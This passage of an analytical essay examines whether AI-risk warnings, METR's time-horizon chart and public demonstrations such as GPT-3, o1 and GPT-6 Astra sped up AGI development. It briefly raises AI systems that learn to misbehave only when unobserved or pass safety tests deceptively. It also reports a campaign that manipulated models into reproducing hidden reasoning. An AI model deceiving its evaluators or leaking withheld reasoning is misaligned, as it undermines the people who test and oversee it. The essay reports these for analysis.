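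Karnofsky thinks some messages are risky on their own, such as that AI is hugely important and may arrive soon, or that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how. The second is risky because "dangerous" implies "powerful". People with only a vague idea of the danger may also stop worrying too early. If developers train their systems until alarming incidents become rare, the systems may have become safe, or they may have learned to misbehave only when nobody can catch them. Someone who knew only that AI was "risky" would probably assume the systems were safe and see no more reason to hold back.

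He would rather people explained that AI could turn against whoever builds it, so even the winner of a race has a reason to be careful. He also wants them to explain that a deceptive AI could pass safety tests, and that companies should show that a system is safe before releasing it. These points take longer to explain, so he recommends having repeated conversations with people who already trust the speaker, rather than writing posts meant to go viral.

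Karnofsky had taken precautions with his earlier essays, which argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He wrote "century" partly because he expected such a long period to be less exciting to the people he was worried about. He discussed the danger before saying how soon AI might come, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them. He doesn't claim to have got the balance right.

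He also doesn't rule out that warnings have sped up AI. In a footnote he allows that a world without them might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but he thinks it would be worse off because almost nobody would be preparing. He is arguing that the warnings did more good than harm, and he leaves open how much they may have sped up AI.

### Warnings as advertising

Marcus cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 as evidence that warnings backfired. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected those conditions and turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus, who quotes the writer Casey Mock at length, argues that years of talk about a technology that would change the course of history had made officials want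 it. In this account, the people giving the warnings expected governments to respond sensibly to a careful argument and had not planned for an official who simply wanted the technology.

The Pentagon had reasons besides the warnings to want the technology. In July 2025 it had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and its staff could judge the models by using them. Together, the contracts are worth at most about 0.1% of what the largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. If the warnings sped up AGI through governments, they more likely did so by making officials reluctant to regulate, or quick to approve power plants and data centres.

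Marcus also argues that the forecasts were badly wrong and that the public may ignore a later warning when AGI really is close. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he wrote that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test". He pointed out, among other things, that models failed to count letters or follow the rules of chess, and he saw no sign that they could outcompete human scientists. His view is harder to defend now that models can complete many software tasks that take an expert a full working day. But warnings could be free publicity even if the forecasts are right, since an accurate warning may be an even better advertisement.

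Other critics think the industry gains from talk of extinction. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, popularised the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into worries. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Such talk may also distract regulators from harms the company is already causing and justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In May 2023 Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two weeks later he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

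The industry's later behaviour suggests that it also expects warnings to do it some harm. OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict rules for AI. Few companies would spend that much to fight rules they thought would help them, though a company can benefit from the publicity while fighting the rules.

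By the time of the 2023 statement, investors also had better evidence than a warning. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and Microsoft had already committed its $10 billion. Anyone could try the product, and a serious investor could ask to see the sales figures. The warnings of 2010 to 2015 could change more minds because they reached people who had no such evidence.

Warnings have also produced some resistance to AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering xAI. Later, the European Union passed its AI Act, which makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks, and California passed a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.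 Neither law limits how large a model can be or how quickly a company can build one, so they have probably delayed AGI very little.

However, even a small chance that warnings lead to a stronger measure could outweigh the effect of their publicity. If spending doubles every year, a permanent 1 percent increase brings AGI forward by about five days. Warnings that raised spending by that much would still slow AGI on average if they raised the chance of a six-month delay by more than about three percentage points. If they raised spending by 10 percent, they would have to raise that chance by more than 25 percentage points, which open letters probably wouldn't do.

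### Experiments on the public

Karnofsky's fear that people will hear a warning as a call to compete can be tested, at least on ordinary citizens. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Each read one of four short texts, then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. People who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperating than with investing. This result is encouraging, but the text they read was specifically about the dangers of racing, which makes it closer to the messages Karnofsky recommends than to the ones he fears.

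In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, though regulators with limited time may react differently from survey participants.

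Neither study measured whether anyone would put more money into AI. Averages can also hide the reaction that matters most. If a warning makes 999 people slightly more cautious and inspires one to start an AI laboratory, the average survey response will still show an increase in caution.

### METR's time-horizon chart

A measurement can have the same effects even without a warning. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit of about thirty people in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Philanthropists pay for most of its work, and AI companies give it free computing power but no money. METR publishes the best-known chart of AI's progress.

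The chart plots each model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

David Rein, a researcher at METR, explained the method on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. METR pays people with the relevant skills to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so that a few very slow attempts don't dominate the average. For some tasks it estimates the time instead. AI agents then try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

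The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds. One is picking out which of several files probably contains a password, which GPT-2 could do in 2019. A harder task is writing a script of twenty or thirty lines to process a table of data. One of the hardest tasks in the original set, repairing a neural network after someone scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words, takes an engineer about eight hours.

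METR introduced the chart in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was then about an hour for the best model. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been about 7 hours by then.

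The pace at which time horizons grow is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal steps on the chart may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

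The chart also mostly covers software and research tasks with answers that a computer can check. A METR (2026) note on the chart's limitations put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. In November METR added tasks that need judgement, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best recent models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

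The gap may be even wider inside companies. Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with figures on real work at OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 percent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. An investor who treats the chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary office could therefore be badly disappointed.

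### A curve to bet on

Some investors treat METR's seven-month doubling as a forecast. Sequoia Capital's January essay, *2026*, declared that AGI had arrived, defining it as "the ability to figure things out". The essay calls the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and extends METR's trend to predict agents that reliably complete a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

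Small changes in the doubling time greatly change such a forecast. Going from a working day to a working century takes between fourteen and fifteen doublings, which is about eight and a half years at seven months each, but less than four and a half at November's pace. An investor who discounts future profits at 10 percent a year would value a payoff almost 50 percent more if it arrived four years sooner.

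It is less clear that the chart caused Sequoia to invest. The firm had backed OpenAI since 2021 and had already invested in several of the start-ups the essay praises. The essay mostly advises founders to use existing models to build products, such as an agent that finds a suitable job candidate in 31 minutes. These products help fund AGI research only indirectly, through the fees start-ups pay the laboratories.

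A New York Times article from April 2026, which The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, makes the much larger claim that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the world's stock markets. The article describes the chart as an obsession among researchers and Wall Street investors. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to beat each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars in hopes of keeping the curve rising. But it names no investor who traded because of the chart, and the companies that spend most can point to fast-growing sales.

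There is better evidence that the chart changes beliefs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, calling the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". If he is right, the chart may have drawn some of those people into the field. That could matter more than its effect on investors, because researchers are harder to add than money.

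### Does the chart help to cause the trend?

An evaluation researcher who wrote a task for METR's test set, and is now less proud of that kind of work, argues that METR's chart partly causes the progress it measures. Investors and AI companies can act on a new figure immediately, while the public can do little with it. Venture capitalists copy each other, so Sequoia's endorsement probably brought in other firms. The curve may then become a schedule that companies invest to keep up with, as Moore's law did. This could happen even if no laboratory trained its models on METR's tasks.

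The researcher thinks the chart probably makes AI more dangerous overall but is unsure, partly because governments use it too and may look after their citizens better than companies do. The proposed remedy is to measure things that imply how developers should behave, such as how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, because a company that wants to score well then has to make its models easier to oversee.

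METR's chart could not have influenced the models released between 2019 and early 2025, because nobody outside METR had seen it yet. Most of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 also happened before the chart was published. According to Rein, a colleague drew the first version around December 2024 using only that year's models, and it showed the horizon doubling every four months. METR found the slower seven-month trend when it added earlier models.

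This means the chart didn't start the trend, but it could still help sustain it. Rein compares the trend to an economic model in which competing firms keep putting in more money and computing power. A famous curve may make it easier to get this spending approved each year. Epoch AI offers a different explanation for the recent speed. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward it for getting them right. They also had good commercial reasons to improve at programming without METR's encouragement.

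The chart's effect is hard to measure, but spending figures suggest a limit on its size. With spending doubling every year, the chart could have brought AGI forward by a month only if it permanently raised spending by about 6 percent, or $43 billion a year at the largest companies' 2026 rate. By comparison, the two funds for young companies that Sequoia announced in October 2025 totaled $950 million. The chart could have caused a $43 billion increase only by reassuring the biggest companies' shareholders, and there is no direct evidence that it reassured them.

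### METR's reasons for measuring

Rein said METR mainly worries that AI systems will take over most of the work of AI research and that progress will suddenly speed up. A single company might then gain enormous power. The company's evidence that a model was safe might also become unreliable, because the model would understand how people were testing it. METR measures software and research skills to find out how close this is. Rein said a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, would make METR a lot more concerned. At the current pace, models would go from 27 hours to 40 in about two months.

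METR's leaders told the Times that they were not rooting for any outcome and wanted policymakers and the public to have time to make good decisions. Their record supports them, because METR has publicised a finding that an organisation trying to promote AI would be unlikely to publicise. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower. Sceptics used the result as evidence that the boom in AI coding was hype. METR later estimated that the tools probably did speed programmers up by about 20 percent.

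The same finding can also prompt opposite responses. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this shortened many people's timelines, and also raises the possibility of stopping the laboratories. An investor could take the estimate as a reason to buy Anthropic's shares, which went on sale that month.

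AI companies already test their own models, so they learn less from METR than outsiders do. This is a good reason to publish if some of those outsiders can slow development down. A government that had agreed in advance to impose limits at a 40-hour horizon would need METR's figures. Without such a commitment, investors and rival developers are the most likely to act quickly on a new figure.

### Who is left to persuade?

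Some people in the AI-safety movement think persuasion used to affect the pace of AGI development but now makes little difference. They say the movement never did much of the world's AI research but for years included a large share of the researchers who took AGI seriously, which is why its members helped found the leading laboratories. They expect that convincing one more friend to join the field would change very little now that many AI researchers accept AGI as possible.

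The opposing view is that most of these researchers accept AGI because it has become respectable, and haven't thought hard about what follows from it. The few who work out these consequences for themselves plan the route to AGI, and many of them go on to help build it. Supporters cite Anthropic, whose staff took self-improving AI seriously while most researchers elsewhere still thought it too strange to discuss. They believe this helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI and DeepMind. But Anthropic also started with several of the people who had built GPT-3, which may explain its success just as well.

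A roadmap also loses its value as it becomes common knowledge. In April 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Times that this was the first year it felt as if AI research might be automated within the year. Repeating that prediction now is unlikely to give any laboratory a new idea, but pointing out a possibility that the laboratories have overlooked still could.

The disagreement is about how much one unusual person can contribute. If 10,000 researchers work on the most capable models and their combined effort doubles every year, one more average researcher would bring AGI forward by a little over an hour. To bring it forward by a month, a newcomer would have to contribute as much as about 600 average researchers. Sutskever may have done so in 2017, when few people with access to large computers believed in scaling. Someone who joins a laboratory in 2026 to work on its existing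 plan is much less likely to.

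## What do rivals gain from learning that a method works?

In 2017 Sutskever had to persuade people that much larger networks would be worth the cost. After OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, a researcher at any other company could make the same case by pointing to it. A demonstration like this can help a rival even if the developer keeps the technique secret, much as Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work.

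### Dead ends, budgets and search

Suppose a project would cost $100 million and be worth $300 million if it succeeded. A company that thinks it has a 25% chance of success expects $75 million back and turns it down. Once a competitor has made the method work, the company mainly doubts whether its own engineers can do the same. If their chance is 80%, the expected return rises to $240 million, and the company can go ahead even if the competitor takes some of its customers.

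The person who approves funding often can't judge the technical argument but can try a product. Bill Gates dropped his objection to funding OpenAI after its researchers showed him a working model.

A demonstration also shortens the search for the method. If a laboratory has six plausible methods, of which one works, and needs two months to test each, it will take three and a half tries on average to find the right one, or seven months. But if it doesn't know whether any of them will work, it may give up after three failures, and half the time it will have stopped too soon. A competitor's success gives it a reason to continue. The competitor's product may also rule out some candidates, since a model that answers in seconds can't depend on hours of calculation. If three candidates remain, the average search takes four months. With a published recipe, the laboratory needs only one try, or two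 months. In this example, the demonstration saves three months and doubles the chance of success, and the recipe saves another two months.

### Cottier's study of GPT-3

The most detailed evidence from AI is in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, built a database from public documents and consulted about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models.

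He studied nine models, including GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it used its whole network for every word and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two, PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer group EleutherAI, seem to have been failed attempts to build a GPT-3-like model.

He looked at four ways a model or an idea can reach another developer:

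- Open publication: the original developer releases it, or lets someone else do so.
- Replication: another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets within 2 percent of the original's performance.
- Incremental research: another developer makes a fairly small change to the method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery: two developers reach the same result independently.

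Until May 2022, rivals got their own GPT-3-like models almost entirely through incremental research. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, has 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. A company that can afford such a model has little reason to make an exact copy, because a better one attracts more customers and more attention from other researchers.

DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't describe Gopher publicly for another year. The first successful replication of GPT-3 took 23 months. Meta released this replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022. It was about 2 percent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across fourteen tests.

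Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and Meta about $1.7 million on OPT-175B's. He was 90 percent confident that the true figure for GPT-3 was $5–33 million, and equally confident that the figure for OPT-175B was $1.5–2.3 million. Most of the saving probably came from better hardware. Meta used a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient, which alone might have cut the cost from $12 million to $2 million. Nvidia would have sold that chip whether or not OpenAI had published anything.

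Knowing that GPT-3 worked was not enough for developers who couldn't pay for computing. EleutherAI tried to replicate it with chips that a cloud company lent for free, but it had too few and built a model about a ninth of the size instead. Cottier was 85 percent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from a company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one.

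### Six months, give or take a year

Barnett and colleagues argue that when one group makes a discovery, another usually makes it at about the same time. Cottier found little sign of this with GPT-3. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have needed six months to find either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

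He started with the growth in computing that developers used for training before GPT-3. Weighing several versions of this trend, he judged that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early, but the result depended heavily on the trend he used. A model of GPT-3's size would have arrived 9 or 17 months later than GPT-3 did under two trends based only on language models, and more than six years later under a short, noisy trend covering AI models of every kind.

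Cottier then adjusted the estimate after talking to researchers. One thought GPT-3 had led other laboratories to move to larger models about a year sooner. Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's senior author, said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. But Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. Interest in such models had also been growing since 2018. Cottier therefore lowered the estimate to six months and widened the interval.

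Nobody announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3, though a year was long enough to build one. That suggests most rivals started only after seeing it. But DeepMind was already working on Gopher's predecessors, and Baidu had published its own scaling results in 2017, so more than one lab made parts of the discovery.

Cottier uses the same estimate of six months, with the same interval, for how much GPT-3 sped up work on larger models at Google and DeepMind. On that estimate, DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 without GPT-3, which is close to the earlier estimate of mid-2021 for Google. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rely on extrapolating past growth in training compute.

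### What DeepMind and Google were missing

Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but had not realized how useful it would be or how predictable the benefits of making it larger were. This fits the earlier account of Google, where nobody senior enough had committed the company's chips to one giant model.

He also ranks the factors that made it easier for developers to build such models, or more likely that they would. He puts publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, followed by free computing power from sponsors and open-source training tools. The publicity came mainly from people using the model. OpenAI had deliberately made its paper dull and skipped its usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in July 2020, when people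 with early access began posting examples of the model writing working code.

Searches by the public are poor evidence of what managers at Google were thinking, and researchers there could have read the paper the day it appeared. Cottier couldn't tell whether rivals reacted to inside knowledge, the paper, or the excitement that followed.

The GPT-3 case also doesn't cleanly separate the demonstration from the technique, because the paper described the model's design and most of its training settings. But Cottier's estimates of the savings from such details are fairly small and don't come close to six months. Knowing all the settings saves a developer about 8 percent of the computing needed for a replication. If OpenAI had also published its training code, Meta would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner.

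The scaling laws are harder to classify because they were both a technique and evidence that a bigger model would be better. Developers could use the published finding to decide how large a model to train, so some of the six months is due to the technique.

OpenAI may eventually have benefited from demonstrating GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind published its work on Chinchilla, a model that outperformed Gopher because DeepMind had made it smaller and trained it on more data. Cottier estimates that applying Chinchilla's lessons cuts the computing needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds. If GPT-3 hastened DeepMind's work, it probably also brought this reduction sooner for everyone, including OpenAI.

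Cottier writes that many of his main conclusions "are not supported by much hard evidence". He studied only a few cases, all of them text models, and did most of the research before September 2022. His intervals express his own confidence, not the result of a statistical test. His ranking of causes is probably more reliable than the number of months he estimates, since a developer's resources are easier to establish than what it would have done in different circumstances.

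### Diffusion cascades

A developer can keep a model to itself while other people release most of what is needed to rebuild it. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. Tools, data sets, smaller models and details of methods spread first, and each makes the full model easier to reproduce.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, which was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Nvidia based a larger model, Megatron, on GPT-2's design and released the training code, which suited Nvidia because it wanted people to train models on its chips. Two years later it published advice on spreading the training of a huge model across thousands of chips. Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all used versions of Nvidia's code. EleutherAI published the Pile, a large collection of text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Meta then offered the finished weights to researchers who applied, and Cottier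 estimates that hundreds or thousands of researchers could get them.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights or training software, yet within two years researchers could obtain a close equivalent. Some developers built one partly because of this secrecy. Meta complained that restricted access kept researchers from studying how such models work, and the international project behind BLOOM, another model of similar size, gave a similar reason.

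Cascades mostly help developers who are behind. Cottier was 90 percent confident that publishing training code this late would speed up leading developers' next models by no more than a month, because they had already written their own. He estimated that even EleutherAI was delayed about two months by missing code and about four weeks by missing data.

### OpenAI's o1

A later model, o1, is a cleaner test because OpenAI showed what the model could do but withheld most details of how it worked. OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. The company had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a scoring system rewards the good ones. According to *OpenAI o1*, a summary of what the company disclosed, the model did better with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not disclose the scoring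 system, the training data or the model's size, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

The general idea was already known. *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a post by an outside observer, says people often discussed reinforcement learning on written reasoning in 2022 and 2023, and asks why no competitor had tried it on a large scale. Part of the reason may be that it was one of many promising ideas. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told Sequoia Capital that his team believed in the general direction but that "the actual path to get here was never clear".

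Journalists had also been reporting since November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a secret method for reasoning. No rival released a comparable model during the ten months of rumours, but several did soon after they could try o1.

| Model | Developer | Release | Time after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks |
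| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| R1, with a published recipe | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks |

The first three models came out before anyone had published a full recipe, so their developers can't have been following one. One possible explanation comes from a second-hand account among AI-safety researchers. According to this account, OpenAI's staff believed that other leading companies had already worked out something similar, when those companies were well behind and unsure whether the method mattered. The release therefore revealed far more than OpenAI expected. The account's source is anonymous, but the dates are consistent with it.

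Ten weeks is too short to start from nothing, however, so these companies must already have been working on reasoning. The models they started from were also improving. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one, and in 2022 most models rarely solved hard problems. Several laboratories may have first had models good enough for the method to work in the same year. The demonstration might then have settled their priorities and hurried their releases, but not started their research.

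### What DeepSeek found for itself

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format, and training then made the better answers more likely.

It did this by comparing each answer's reward with the average for its group:

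advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. It therefore doesn't need the second model, often about as large as the first, that the usual method uses to estimate how well an answer is going. Suppose the model gives 16 answers, all in the correct format, and 4 are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

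During training, R1-Zero's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had taught it to. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added several thousand examples of clear reasoning and further rounds of training to produce R1. The newsletter article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reported that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

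DeepSeek had published the central algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. It also designed its own scoring system. Guo and colleagues decided against using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek could still have learned from o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning would work, and that longer reasoning was a sign of success rather than a waste of computing.

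American officials and companies suggested another source. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Sacks gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI repeated the charge a year later in a memo to US lawmakers, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026).

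DeepSeek told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained its base model, the general language model it later developed into R1, on web pages containing many answers from those models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one of the referees. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, he says he can't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the training method works well enough without copying. Independent discovery of the method is therefore the better explanation, though DeepSeek's base model probably learned something from OpenAI's text. In Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also credited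 open research, saying that DeepSeek had built new ideas "on top of other people's work".

### What others did with the recipe

Before DeepSeek released R1, dozens of papers claimed to explain how OpenAI's o1 worked, and most were probably wrong. Some proposed elaborate searches through possible lines of reasoning. The R1 paper showed that a much simpler method was enough, which saved other researchers from testing the complicated ones.

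Within weeks, Hugging Face and the Open Thoughts project were rebuilding the parts that DeepSeek had not released, including the training data. Tunstall told Fortune (2025) that he expected an "explosion" of data sets and of insights into training such models. DeepSeek had also used R1's outputs to train smaller models that researchers could download. One with 32 billion parameters beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on every benchmark DeepSeek tried. This was another diffusion cascade, but it started from a published method and took weeks rather than the years that the GPT-3 cascade took.

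Cost explains much of the difference. Scientific American reports that training R1 from its base model cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model itself. A laboratory that already had a good base model could therefore add reasoning for about 5 percent of the total, though that figure probably leaves out failed experiments. Publishing the method made more difference for R1 because rivals mainly lacked the knowledge, whereas a rival that knew GPT-3's method still had to find millions of dollars for computing.

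By September 2025, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Stanford's CS224R course taught the recipe in 2026. The leading companies may have gained less. Google had a reasoning model before DeepSeek published, and Anthropic had probably done most of the work on its own by then, since it released it only five weeks later.

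### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the start of September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation on which OpenAI's previous model had scored 7.8 percent. Any competitor could see from these scores that something important had changed.

In this case, outsiders learned of the probable technique almost as soon as they saw the results. Before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved the model's performance and would make it reveal less of its thinking. The rumoured design is a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times before producing each word. Raschka describes existing public research on this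 idea, so a rival would mainly have needed to know that it worked in a leading model.

Some rivals may not have needed even that. At about the same time, *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*, in the newsletter The Information, described such changes as spreading across several companies. If these companies were using the same technique, they had too little time to copy it from the finished product. They more likely followed the same public research or heard about the work from people at OpenAI.

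A product also gives competitors something to train on. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, the company said it had stopped a campaign, active since early July, whose operators manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, without breaking into its systems. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered allegations that two Chinese companies had trained newer models on Astra's outputs. If the allegations are true, these companies gained some of Astra's abilities without learning how OpenAI produced them. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may therefore explain some of the quick catching up that seems to come from learning that a method works.

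### Demonstration or technique?

For leading laboratories, seeing that a method worked seems to have mattered most. Cottier's estimates imply that GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind about six months, while published code and settings would have saved them weeks. Rivals had no recipe for o1, but they released reasoning models ten to fourteen weeks after it. A reasonable guess is that about three-quarters of the time they saved came from learning that the method worked and was worth a large budget. The share would be lower if the scaling laws count as a technique, or if distillation helped more than DeepSeek admits.

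For universities, start-ups and volunteers, learning the technique mattered more than knowing that it worked. EleutherAI knew what GPT-3 could do but couldn't afford to match it, and most outsiders learned how to train a reasoning model only when DeepSeek published its method. A company that sells access to a model but keeps its training method secret therefore holds back its weaker competitors much more than its strongest ones.

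A demonstration that saves rivals six months may bring AGI forward by less than that, or not at all. OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 worked, so demonstrating it could speed up OpenAI's own research only through competition, new investment or discoveries that rivals made and shared. If a rival makes the last advance needed for AGI, and started six months earlier because of a demonstration, AGI could arrive up to six months sooner. The date doesn't change if the leader makes that advance and none of these effects sped up its work.

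## Does open publication speed up research?

After DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, other researchers could skip months of guesswork and catch up sooner. But a company that expects competitors to copy its next discovery may spend less on looking for it. Publication therefore speeds up the field as a whole only if the time it saves outweighs the research that companies stop funding as a result. Economists have measured parts of this trade-off in biology and in wartime science, and physicists argued about it in 1939 over nuclear fission.

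### Bostrom's analysis

In one of the first academic papers on openness in AI, Bostrom (2017) separated its effects by how long they take. In the short term, releasing an existing algorithm lets more people use it without leaving less for anyone else. He expected this gain to be small because AI companies already published so much.

Given enough time for new research, openness affects its pace in two opposing ways. Researchers at different organisations repeat less of each other's work and don't have to negotiate licences for overlapping patents. But companies have less reason to invest in research, because they can't charge much for an idea their competitors can also use, an argument that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Suppose a training method would cost $40 million to develop and earn its inventor $60 million if nobody else had it. If publication let competitors take half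 of those earnings, the company would expect to earn only $30 million and would drop the project.

Companies publish anyway, and Bostrom gives several commercial reasons. Researchers, especially the most able young ones, want to build a reputation, so a company that forbids publication has trouble hiring them. Companies also do original research to maintain their ability to understand and use other people's research, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even after publishing.

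A company may also own what economists call a complementary asset, something that the new idea makes more valuable. In one of his examples, a mining company invents a way to reach difficult ore and profits from its own deposits even if every competitor copies the method. Nvidia was in a similar position when it released its training code, because it sells chips. A laboratory whose only product is access to its model has much less to gain this way.

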